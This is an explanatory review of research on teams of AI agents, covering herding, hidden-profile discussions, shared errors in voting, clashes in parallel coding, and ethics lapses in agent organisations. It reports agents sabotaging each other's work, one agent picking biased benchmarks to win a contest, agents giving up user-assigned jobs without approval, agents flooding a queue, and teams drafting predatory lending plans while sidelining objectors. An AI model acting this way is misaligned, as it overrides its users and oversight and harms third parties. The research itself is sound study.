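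The original human markets partly corrected themselves. In 15 of 16 worlds, people's choices were closer to the independent ranking in the second half than in the first. The models' choices moved in no consistent direction. The comparison is rough, though, because the people listened to different songs and could sample as many as they wanted.

These agents may have herded when the traders didn't because their private evidence was weaker. A trader had a numerical signal with a stated accuracy, while an agent choosing songs picked its four from titles alone. An early lead also brought a song more readers, and agents could recommend only songs they had picked. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents pick 12 songs instead of four, the worlds diverged less. The experiments also used different models and tasks, so this explanation is tentative.

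Telling a model how many peers chose each answer may exaggerate herding. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) revisits an earlier experiment that did this. The best models recognised what the experiment was testing. When the agents instead had to learn each other's views from a round-table discussion, the herd effect shrank, and in some versions disappeared.

### A hiring decision with the facts spread out

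Independent votes prevent a cascade, but they are useless against a hidden profile. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced this kind of task in 1985. Suppose four agents must hire either Ruth or Karl, and every strength counts equally:

| | Ruth's strengths | Karl's strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Known to all four agents | 3 | 1 |
| Known to only one agent | 0 | 1 for each agent |
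| What any one agent can see | 3 | 2 |
| What the group has in total | 3 | 5 |

Karl is the better candidate, but all four voters would choose Ruth if they voted before any discussion. Adding voters with the same kind of information wouldn't help, because each would also be more likely to be wrong than right.

Discussion can fix this only if it goes on long enough. After one agent shares its private fact about Karl, it still sees Ruth ahead by three strengths to two, while the other three agents see a tie at three each. After a second agent speaks, two agents favour Karl and two see a tie. All four favour Karl only after a third agent speaks. A group that votes after only one agent has spoken could easily still hire Ruth.

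Human groups do badly at such tasks. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, cite a review of 25 years of studies in which groups spent much more time discussing facts that everyone knew than facts that only one member knew. A fact that several people know is more likely to come up, and when it does, others can confirm it.

### How often teams of agents find the right option

In the experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026, groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as candidates, investments or properties, and then voted. Each model took part in 400 episodes. A majority chose the better option in about 85% of episodes with Claude Mythos 5, but in only 17–36% with the other Claude models, which is worse than tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts was right in nearly every episode, so the decisions themselves were easy.

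*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduced HiddenBench, a larger test with 65 tasks. Across 15 models, teams chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. The best team, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%. Discussion did not improve GPT-5 Nano's results. These models are all well behind today's best.

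One task shows why an agent may not realise that its fact matters. Four agents must choose where to evacuate to, and all of them know that a bridge leads to West City. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Only the two facts together rule out the bridge, so an agent that mentions only facts that seem decisive on their own would not mention the river.

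Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to people. Human groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start. Groups of GPT-4.1 agents did worse than human groups, at 23.3%, but GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had all the facts from the start, at 73.3%.

Larger groups seemed to benefit less from discussion, which raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 34.8 percentage points in groups of three but only 0.6 in groups of seven. However, each group size had different tasks, and there were only five tasks for groups of seven.

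### Facts that go unsaid, dropped or disbelieved

A decisive fact can fail to change the group's answer because the agent that holds it never mentions it, mentions it but drops it when the others agree on something else, or presses it and isn't believed. Anthropic compares its results to studies of people in which group members don't volunteer facts or don't press them, but it gives no separate figures for the two failures.

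Li and colleagues found strong evidence that agents often don't share the facts they know. They reran 18 of their tasks with software that added everything an agent knew to its first message. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 17.3% to 98.2%. The models and tasks were the same, so the agents could use the facts once they had them and were willing to believe what their peers told them.

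In the transcripts, weaker models often agreed on an option before sharing the hidden facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better partly because it recognized when a peer gave new information and prompted the group for anything else that was missing.

Agents seem less willing to accept a peer's judgement than a peer's facts. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four agents, run on the small models Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon. One agent, the expert, had NASA's reasons for the correct ranking. The teams' rankings contained 78.7% more error than the expert's, and 81.8% more when the researchers told the team who the expert was.

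The agents tended to compromise. In one discussion, the expert explained that a portable heater was of little use because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon in heated suits. A colleague acknowledged that the expert had a point, then proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. Teams made larger errors when non-experts compromised more and when the expert made concessions. These are correlations, and they weren't statistically significant on a similar task about a shipwreck.

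Pappu and colleagues also used a hidden-profile task, in which each agent had private information about one candidate for student president. When no agent knew who held which information, the teams' error was 66.0% higher than the best-informed member's. When the team knew which agent was the expert on each candidate, the gap fell to 17.3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Knowing each agent's area of expertise seems to help more than knowing which agent is best overall, though this comparison is based on 30 runs per condition.

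On five academic tests with stronger models, Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell short of their best member by 6.3–41.1%. These figures, the paper's best known, are easy to misread because the "best member" can change with every question. The standard is roughly the score a team would get by always following an agent with the right answer, if there is one. Compared with the best single model on each test, ordinary teams were at most two percentage points behind on four tests and 10.5 points behind on the fifth. Teams that learned which agent was strongest on each question beat the best single model on four tests.

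### Getting the missing facts into the discussion

Li and colleagues tested several changes to the discussion. The table shows accuracy before and after each change, except in the row for longer discussions.

| Change | Tasks | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold 5, 15 or 20 rounds of discussion | 3 | 10.8%, 23.3%, 13.3% | Not tested |
| Tell agents to share everything they know | 3 | 20–24% → 46.7% | Not tested |
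| Tell one agent in four to dissent | 3 | 23.3% → 49.2% | 88.9% → 30.6% |
| Have a separate agent summarise each round | 18 | 3.7% → 24.1% | 17.3% → 71.3% |
| Exchange facts and doubts, then decide | 18 | 3.7% → 80.0% | 17.3% → 72.7% |
| Post every agent's facts at the start | 18 | 3.7% → 92.6% | 17.3% → 98.2% |

Delaying the vote helps little if agents spend the extra time repeating what everyone already knows. Telling agents to share everything still left GPT-4.1 well below the 73.3% it scored when agents had full information. Adding a dissenter helped GPT-4.1 but badly hurt Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already doing well on the three tasks tested.

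The exchange-then-decide procedure is the most practical of these remedies. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarise the strongest evidence and what is still uncertain before they vote. Nobody tells them that the facts are unevenly spread, so a designer can use the procedure without knowing whether there is a hidden profile.

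The gains may be smaller than they look, because the starting scores on the 18 tasks are strangely low. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% on the full set of 65 tasks but 17.3% on these 18, even though 15 of them were chosen at random. The procedure's 72.7% would still be a worthwhile improvement over 55.0%.

Babu and colleagues used a controller to manage the discussion turn by turn. When agents start repeating themselves, it asks the quietest one for a relevant fact that nobody has mentioned. When the group is confident but recent messages have added little evidence, it tells the agent that disagrees most to challenge the leading answer. On HiddenBench, average accuracy across 12 models was 83% with a simple rule-based controller and 26% when agents took turns. Prompting the quiet agents mattered most, and removing the challenges had only a modest effect.

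With the controller, teams scored higher than agents that had all the facts, which averaged about 70%. But those agents answered without discussion, while the controller tries out several next messages before choosing one, so the team used far more computation. The scores also seem to come from different sets of runs, since the controller's are fractions of 45 and the others are fractions of 195. The improvement over taking turns is probably too large to come from differences between the sets of runs, but the lead over fully informed agents is less certain.

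None of these experiments measured the effect of having agents commit to private first answers. This should help a lot in a cascade, because it preserves evidence that later agents would otherwise hide by copying earlier answers. In a hidden profile, though, most first answers are wrong, and recording them may only make the false consensus look stronger. Pappu and colleagues collected individual opinions before every discussion, and their teams still fell short.

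Asking agents to record their evidence as well as their answer would help in both situations. If the agents in the line had passed on their private evidence, the 101st agent could have been right more than 99.9% of the time. With their evidence on record, the four recruiters could have hired Karl without a long debate.

This works only if the evidence is true. Anthropic also ran an experiment in which an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy fell to 62% for Claude Sonnet models, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Making agents more willing to trust a claim made by only one agent would help with hidden profiles but make a liar more dangerous. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a careful agent could catch the liar by comparing them. In a hidden profile, only one agent holds each decisive fact, and its peers can't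 check the fact unless they can see where it came from.

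## How identical agents make the same mistake at once

If five agents run on the same model, and that model tends to get a question wrong, all five may give the same wrong answer without influencing each other. Reid and colleagues call this monoculture collapse and list it separately from conformity. Hiding peers' answers prevents conformity, but not mistakes that every agent would make alone.

### What a shared mistake does to a vote

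A majority of five independent agents, each right 60% of the time on questions with two options, is right 68.3% of the time. Now suppose that on 30% of questions the agents share a common draw, meaning that all five give the same answer, which is right 60% of the time. On the rest they answer independently. The majority is then right

0.7 × 68.3% + 0.3 × 60% = 65.8%

of the time. With full sharing, the gain from voting disappears. Even with partial sharing, adding agents can't raise accuracy above 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 60%, or 88%.

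Sharing reduces the reliability of a unanimous vote even more. When five independent agents all agree, they are right 88.4% of the time, but with the 30% common draw this falls to 64.8%. Unanimous agreement is then very weak evidence that an answer is correct.

### Eighteen agents, one name

In August 2026, Anthropic described several experiments in which agents made the same choice from a huge range of options. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop that gave no guidance on subject, several agents titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

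Agents also played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, or betraying the others, but all do badly if everyone defects. They settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards. They could communicate in this game, so their similarity may not fully explain why they defected together.

The most extreme case involved a job queue with limited capacity. Agents that had no other way to coordinate wrote background programs that contacted the queue 30 times a second. In one run, the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

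This failure does harm only when agents interact. Suppose a queue can handle 1,000 requests a second. One agent can send 30 a second without trouble, but forty such agents send 1,200 and overload the queue. A shared wrong answer is different because each agent would be wrong on its own. Putting the agents in a team only reveals that error or hides it behind an apparent consensus.

The remedies differ too. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, which might stop them from flooding a queue. But agents with the same misconception could agree on the wrong answer there. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude, but still to be more alike than people are.

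### Asking one model thirty times

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much a team of copies can gain from averaging. They gave 15 small and medium-sized open models 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. They then split the error in each answer into two parts:

error = the model's average error on that question + the scatter of this one answer

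The scatter in the copies' answers was essentially uncorrelated between teammates. But every copy shares the model's average error, which accounted for about 91% of the variation in error for the typical model. Averaging the answers can remove only the scatter, so a team of 30 had just 1.7% less error than a single agent. If the answers had been scattered evenly around the truth, the team would have had 74–79% less error.

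Debate brought the copies' answers closer together but made them only slightly more accurate. Three rounds reduced the spread of answers within teams by 93% and left the shared error unchanged. Agents that revised their answers alone had the same small gain in accuracy. Raising the randomness setting from 0.4 to 1.0 more than quadrupled the spread in the four models tested, but changed the team's error by at most about 1%.

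Li and Hai (2026), *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, found a similar result for voting. They had 28 models accept or reject items such as computer programs and solutions to maths problems. Taking the majority of three answers from one model brought almost no improvement.

### Shared errors across different models

Different models share many errors too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42.3% on the other. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% and 12.7% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

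This measure covers only questions that both models missed, so it doesn't show how often two models miss the same question. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader measure which, like kappa, scores agreement beyond chance. Chance agreement here depends on the models' accuracy. Two independent models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions will agree on about 81% of them, mostly because both are right. Two models with the same accuracy that agree on 90% have a similarity of 0.46. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option. Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, the more capable a model was, the more similar it was to models of comparable accuracy from other developers.

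The same problem appears in newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families answered questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges by the earlier formula for correlated sources. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

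Li and Hai give a formula for the error that remains however many models vote. They treat each model's judgement as a mixture of a component that all the models share and one of its own, both normally distributed. If each model is right with probability p, the majority's error rate approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between the models' underlying judgements. (This is usually higher than the correlation between their errors.) Models from different families had an average ρ of about 0.6. With p at 80%, an unlimited number of such models would still be wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one model.

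### Are some questions just hard?

Models might fail together because some questions are hard for all of them. Suppose five agents are each right 90% of the time on easy two-option questions and 30% of the time on hard ones, and that a test has equal numbers of each. Even if the agents answer each question independently, their errors will have a correlation of 0.375 across the whole test. A majority vote will be right on 99.1% of the easy questions but only 16.3% of the hard ones. Its overall accuracy will be 57.7%, lower than the 60% each agent scores alone.

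The difficulty of the questions may therefore explain why errors are correlated, but correlated errors make the vote less reliable whatever their cause. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because replacing copies with different models won't help on questions that mislead every model.

To adjust for difficulty, Kohli used questions that 100 people had answered and treated a question as harder if people disagreed more on it. The nine models' majority scored 72.0% on the main set, against about 94% for simulated independent judges. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of this gap when Kohli divided the questions into three levels of difficulty, and 13.5% with ten levels. Even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. But human disagreement measures how hard a question is for people, and a question that people find easy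 may still mislead every model.

Hossain and colleagues instead measured difficulty by how well smaller open models answered the questions. This barely changed the average correlation between the strongest models, which went from 0.465 to 0.467 on one dataset and from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. But on the first dataset, the strong models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the smaller models, so the smaller models' failures are a poor guide to what the strong ones find hard. Goel and colleagues compared harder questions with easier ones and found that similarity was only slightly higher on the harder ones.

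A question may also have one especially tempting wrong answer. Tieman and Markou (2026) adjusted for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, which tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question would match, and counted only agreement beyond that level. On all ten benchmarks, pairs shared fewer wrong answers when their responses to unrelated prompts differed more in structure, though the association was modest. This is good evidence that some shared errors come from similarities between particular models and not just from the questions.

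Mistakes in the answer key can also look like shared errors, since every model that gives the right answer gets marked wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their questions as possible cases, but removing those questions changed the average shared error by only about 5%.

No adjustment can fully separate a question's difficulty from flaws that models share, because a question that every model gets wrong is by definition hard for models. But models clearly also make the same errors on many questions that people don't find hard.

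### Does mixing models help?

Errors are less correlated between different models than between copies of one model, so mixing models should make a vote more reliable. Mixing does help when the models are about equally good. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, a mixed team of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of a single model. In Tieman and Markou's study, the majority vote of five-model teams chosen for diversity was wrong on 11.4 of every 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other teams of similar ability.

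In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, a panel of 21 judge configurations did better than each of its members. The judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so the panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

A designer who wants variety often has to accept weaker models. Suppose three independent agents are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. Their majority is right only 79.2% of the time, because the two weaker agents can outvote the strong one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar real case. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority was right on only 84.3%, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

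| Questions | Mixed group's vote | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, MNLI (Kohli) | 72.0% | 71.8%, best single model |
| Inference, SNLI (Kohli) | 77.7% | 84.2%, best single model |
| Inference, AlphaNLI (Kohli) | 88.7% | 91.2%, best single model |
| Colombian law | 84.3% | 90.5%, best single model |
| Judging responses, RewardBench (Hossain and colleagues) | 91.5% | 93.3%, vote of GPT, Claude and Grok |
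| Judging responses, PKU-SafeRLHF (Hossain and colleagues) | 71.3% | 68.0%, vote of GPT, Claude and Grok |

Hossain and colleagues found that a panel whose judges are more independent can still score lower. On RewardBench, their mixed panel of 11 models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges and their panel of three strong models to only 1.4, yet the strong panel scored higher. The mixed panel scored higher on PKU-SafeRLHF, but its 71.3% was about the same as the three strong models' average score when each judged alone.

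A new member can also lower a panel's accuracy without being especially weak. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from Kohli's panel raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, although four of the other eight models were less accurate than Gemini. Its errors closely matched those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, so it probably added a third vote to mistakes those two already shared. Choosing one model from each family didn't make the errors independent, and the three most similar pairs in the panel each combined models from different families.

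Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 4,928 mixtures, and none did significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. Among the five-model mixtures, a team's error depended almost entirely on its members' average accuracy and hardly at all on how correlated their errors were. When Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated a job market, employers made the best hires when they used the latest models, even though those models were more correlated than models chosen at random.

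These comparisons somewhat understate the value of mixing models, because a designer can't tell which model is best without test questions whose answers are known. A designer who has none can use a mixed team to reduce the risk of relying on a bad model. Even a small set of test questions lets the designer check whether each additional model improves the vote.

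## How agents get in the way of each other's work

A team can also fail even when every agent does its own part correctly. To make its work fit with the others' work, an agent has to know which parts they are doing, what they have changed and what they plan to do next. It often has to guess, because each agent has its own context and may be editing its own copy of the files.

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example in which two agents work on software that reads prices from a database. One agent speeds it up by storing a copy of each price after the first lookup, and makes the existing update function delete the copy whenever it changes a price. Meanwhile, the other agent adds a function that updates many prices at once. This function writes straight to the database, because the second agent's version of the code has no stored copies.

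Both changes pass their own tests and merge without a conflict. But if someone looks up a price of 100 and then uses the new function to cut it to 80, the software will keep returning the stored price of 100. A single agent doing both jobs could make this mistake too, but it would at least have seen the stored copies before it wrote the second function.

### What a pair of agents loses

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much worse agents do when they split a job like this. Each of its 652 tasks is to add two new features to an open-source project. Two agents take one feature each and can message each other at any time, but neither can see the other's files. Software then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. In the baseline, one agent adds both features.

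A single GPT-5 agent completed 315 tasks and a pair completed 183. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the numbers were 307 and 168. Across all five models, pairs completed 46% fewer tasks than single agents. The paper also reports a loss of 41%, which weights all levels of difficulty equally, and a loss of 30% in its abstract. The single agent had the same information as the pair. Each agent could take up to 100 actions, so a pair could take 200, and a shortage of compute can't explain the loss.

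Larger groups did worse still. On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought an extra feature, success would have fallen even at the pairs' success rate per feature, but only to about 57% with three agents and 47% with four.

Newer models have the same trouble. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, gave pairs of agents requests from two programmers who hadn't consulted each other. In "contradictory" tasks, both requests change the same code, and only a joint design satisfies both. In "complementary" tasks, the agents write separate parts that have to fit together. These are the success rates for Claude Opus 4.8:

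| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents at once, each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| Two agents at once, exchanging messages | 20% | 63% |
| The same, with each also shown the other's request | 56% | 83% |
| One agent after the other | 54% | 77% |

When agents worked at the same time on contradictory tasks, each agent's half passed its own tests in 58% of the failures. Letting agents run those tests as they worked didn't solve the problem. Two unaware agents with their own tests succeeded 38% of the time on contradictory tasks, while a single agent that could run the tests for both requests succeeded 98% of the time.

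Both benchmarks use tasks chosen to cause clashes, so neither measures how common clashes are. Xia and colleagues looked for them in 417 pairs of real changes to Django, a web framework. In 834 runs, they found only one in which the combined changes failed a test that each had passed alone. Their first count was much higher, partly because they had run more tests on the merged code than on the separate changes. When they built tasks around a breaking change to real Django code, 105 of 108 runs failed. Human programmers had reviewed the real changes and may have removed clashes, so the rate for agents working without review is still unknown.

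### Why talking helps so little

Messages made no significant difference to success in CooperBench. Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps communicating, but pairs succeeded 17.1% of the time on average with messages and 17.6% without. Messages did reduce merge conflicts. When an agent's first message contained a plan, 29.4% of runs had a conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Khatua and colleagues explain that agents often agreed on where each would edit but not on what the code should do. In one case, two agents agreed on which lines of a file each would edit but never discussed which values their code should use.

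They also read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, one agent had clearly described its work, but the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. The remaining 26% were failures to communicate, such as unanswered questions. *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), a Stanford HAI article about the study, includes an example of an agent replying to a message without taking it in. One agent warned its partner that adding a certain heading and the first agent's code would make their two versions conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including both.

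Agents also often read messages too late or not at all. In the experiment by Mediratta and colleagues, agents never read about a third of the messages, and read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. (Lead agents make a similar mistake when they submit their work before colleagues reply.) Most conversations in the experiment reached a concrete agreement, but some of those runs still failed, for example because each agent left the merging to the other.

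Agents did much better when they knew what their partner had been asked to do. In 85% of conversations about contradictory tasks, they then chose one agent to own the disputed code. Runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest, though agents may find it easier to agree on an owner when the task is easier.

Agents that can see a peer's work may still overwrite it if they don't know its purpose. When agents worked in turn, the later agent overwrote its predecessor's work in 30% of handovers if it was shown the history of earlier edits, and in 15% if it wasn't. The transcripts suggest that agents shown the history compared the earlier edits with their own request and mistook them for failed attempts at it. Without the history, agents sometimes treated the same code as part of the existing software and built on it.

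### Whether agents track what others know

These mistakes might come from a weakness in theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe and intend. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) looked for evidence of this in recorded runs that the MAST dataset labels as misalignment between agents. They wanted cases where it was clear what one agent knew or believed, and what the other should therefore have done. In one case, a programming agent entered hours and minutes in a field that accepts only a whole number from 0 to 23. A testing agent then tested the schedule without first checking the format the programming agent had used.

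Ishfaq and Melo examined 242 runs, of which only 39 (16%) clearly showed an agent misjudging its peer. Many of the others were dominated by repetitive loops or conflicting software settings. A label of misalignment is therefore weak evidence that an agent misjudged its peer, though some of the unclear runs may have included such mistakes. Ishfaq and Melo also tried to train a small model on the 39 cases, but the model barely changed, so the experiment doesn't show whether such training would help.

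Knowing what a partner believes may not be enough for agents to coordinate either. According to Ishfaq and Melo, *EnactToM* (2026) found that leading models could state a partner's beliefs but scored 0% on hard tasks that required acting on them.

Deciding who does what can be much harder for agents than other kinds of coordination. *CoCoBench* (2026) tests teams on simulated physical tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more than 90% of the time when agents had to act in order, take turns with something only one could use at a time, or hand something over, but only 57.3% of the time when they had to divide the work. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% on dividing the work and at least 85.7% on the other three skills. Two smaller models from the same companies scored above 80% on dividing the work, so greater general ability doesn't seem to solve this problem.

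### Eighty agents and one game

In August 2026, Anthropic reported on teams of up to 80 agents that spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. An agent's proposed change became part of the game only when someone merged it into the main version of the shared code.

A team of 80 Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and a team of 80 Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but most were never merged. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview teams merged most of their changes, but mainly because their agents hardly worked together. The median agent in these teams had written nearly all the code in the files it worked on. Only the Sonnet 5 team merged most of its changes while also sharing a good deal of code among its agents.

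All the games were bad. They ran at unplayable speeds and had baffling interfaces. Giving agents fixed roles, or making one the chief executive, made little difference. Anthropic also blames the models' poor taste in games, and it didn't compare the teams with a single agent, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the problem was due to teamwork. The share of changes merged is a limited measure of coordination, because agents that stay out of each other's files will have few conflicts even if the parts they write don't fit together.

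Teams did better at a job in which agents depended little on each other's work. Anthropic had 45 Mythos Preview agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. The agents shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings and found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million.

This isn't a fair comparison, because the independent agents were told to search only the core code, and about half of the flaws the team found were elsewhere. Within the core code, the two methods found similar numbers of flaws per token. Only 12 flaws were found by both, so the methods were largely complementary. The team's agents could also choose where to search, and some built tools or specialised in one kind of flaw. Most importantly, unlike in the game, an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil anyone else's discovery.

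### Three agents with incompatible orders

In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents running on the same model each had to rewrite the same server's software in a different programming language, so no division of the work could have satisfied them all. At first, none of the agents knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work and protected their own. Anthropic classified an episode as ending by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled when time ran out.

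The 98% figure reflects only how the episodes ended. In some of them, one Mythos 5 agent won by force before reversing what it had done. Agents that made a truce had usually realised that the others were following conflicting orders and weren't hostile. Many apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked for a human to step in.

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents instead ended the fight by agreeing, without any user's approval, to a contest between the three versions of the software. The agent working in Rust looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and gave up the job their users had assigned them.

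The basic conflict came from the orders themselves, since a single agent given all three couldn't have carried them out either. The interaction between agents did cause the sabotage, which requires more than one agent. A single agent would also have seen immediately that the orders were incompatible and could have asked which one to follow.

### Dividing files and sharing plans

The most obvious remedy is to give each agent its own files. Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, compared two ways of doing this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In both, a manager agent works out how the parts of a job depend on each other, then assigns them to engineer agents. In one version, the engineers share a workspace and are just told to stay out of each other's files. In the other, each engineer has a separate copy of the code, tests its own work and submits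 it for merging.

| Arrangement | Reproducing research papers | Writing software libraries |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 57.2% | 53.1% |
| Team in one workspace, told to keep apart | 55.5% | 56.1% |
| Team with separate copies and tested merging | 63.3% | 59.1% |

Separate copies worked better than instructions alone. Doubling a single agent's step limit brought little or no gain, so the extra compute probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. But the team cost twice as much as one agent on the papers and four times as much on the libraries, and took longer on both. On the libraries, eight engineers did worse than four.

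Ownership also fails if an important file has no owner. In one run, the manager never assigned a file that much of the other code depended on, and the finished code passed 8.7% of the tests. In another run, the manager did assign that file, and the code passed 34.3%.

Separate files would not have prevented the error with the stored prices either, because the second agent needed to know about a change in code it might never have opened. A shared plan can supply that information. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) tested this with one agent that changed an amount from dollars to cents and another that used the amount to calculate a total. Claude Opus 4.8 failed in all 15 runs with no coordination, and in all 15 with a vague warning that a teammate might be editing something. It succeeded in all 15 with a plan that described the new format and set the order of merging.

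The plan gave the second agent exactly the fact it needed, so its success is not surprising. Muku also wrote the list of files and dependencies by hand, which would be much harder for a large project. Xia and colleagues similarly prevented the failure in 82% of runs with an accurate message about the other agent's change, but that change was already finished. Agents working at the same time may have only half-formed plans to share.

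### Enforcing promises and asking a human

Software can also hold agents to what they say they will do. In *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026), before writing any code, agents declare which parts of the codebase they will change. If two declarations overlap, the software makes one agent wait for the other. On 30 pairs of features from CooperBench, this method raised the success rate from 23.3% to 50.0%. But the software made agents take turns in 96.7% of runs, and agents that always took turns also succeeded 50.0% of the time. The gain therefore came almost entirely from giving up parallel work.

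A more selective version let more agents work at once but succeeded in only 22.2% of runs. The software stopped 46 of this version's 90 runs because an agent tried to change code it had not declared. In 45 of these, the agent had declared the right file but not the right part of it. Programmers often find out what they need to change only after they start, so a useful system of commitments has to let agents revise them.

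Taking turns makes sense for two agents whose tasks overlap heavily. Mediratta and colleagues point out that it becomes impractical with hundreds of agents, because most of them would be waiting. For larger teams, a designer could let agents work in parallel on clearly separate parts, assign closely connected parts to one agent, and test the combined result often.

None of these methods can settle which of three incompatible orders to follow. Only the people who gave the orders, or someone with authority over them, can decide that. The experiments did not test how well human arbitration works, but the server experiment suggests that agents should stop and ask for it as soon as they find that another agent has a conflicting order, before either undoes the other's work. Many of the agents that made a truce did ask for a human, but only after the sabotage had begun.

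## How responsibility thins out and rule-breaking spreads in agent teams

The agents that fought over the server had incompatible orders. But even agents that share a goal can do things as a team that one of them would avoid alone. Sometimes this happens because each agent does only its own part and none checks whether the combined work does harm. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it in bystanders, who are less likely to help in an emergency when other people are present. An agent can also copy a peer that it sees breaking a rule.

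### A bank that wants higher profits

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same 12 jobs to single agents and to teams. Two were software jobs and ten were requests to a consulting firm, each modelled on conduct that a US federal agency had penalised. In one of the consulting jobs, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25%. Its most profitable customers were those who extended their loans and paid late fees, often poorer households and members of minorities. A single agent refused to help target them and proposed fairer loans instead. A team wrote a plan that focused on areas with household incomes below $45,000 and told the bank to keep records to defend itself against regulators.

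Language models scored each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics. The ethics rubric came from Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on ethics but lower on business value. Part of the ethics gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals score very well on ethics. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points, or 1.59 standard deviations, which is very large. Human raters who didn't know where the proposals came from found a smaller gap of 0.87 standard deviations in a sample of 74.

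Teams refused less often partly because the other agents stopped emailing those that objected and carried on with whoever was willing. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, contributed without considering ethics, while those with broader roles raised concerns.

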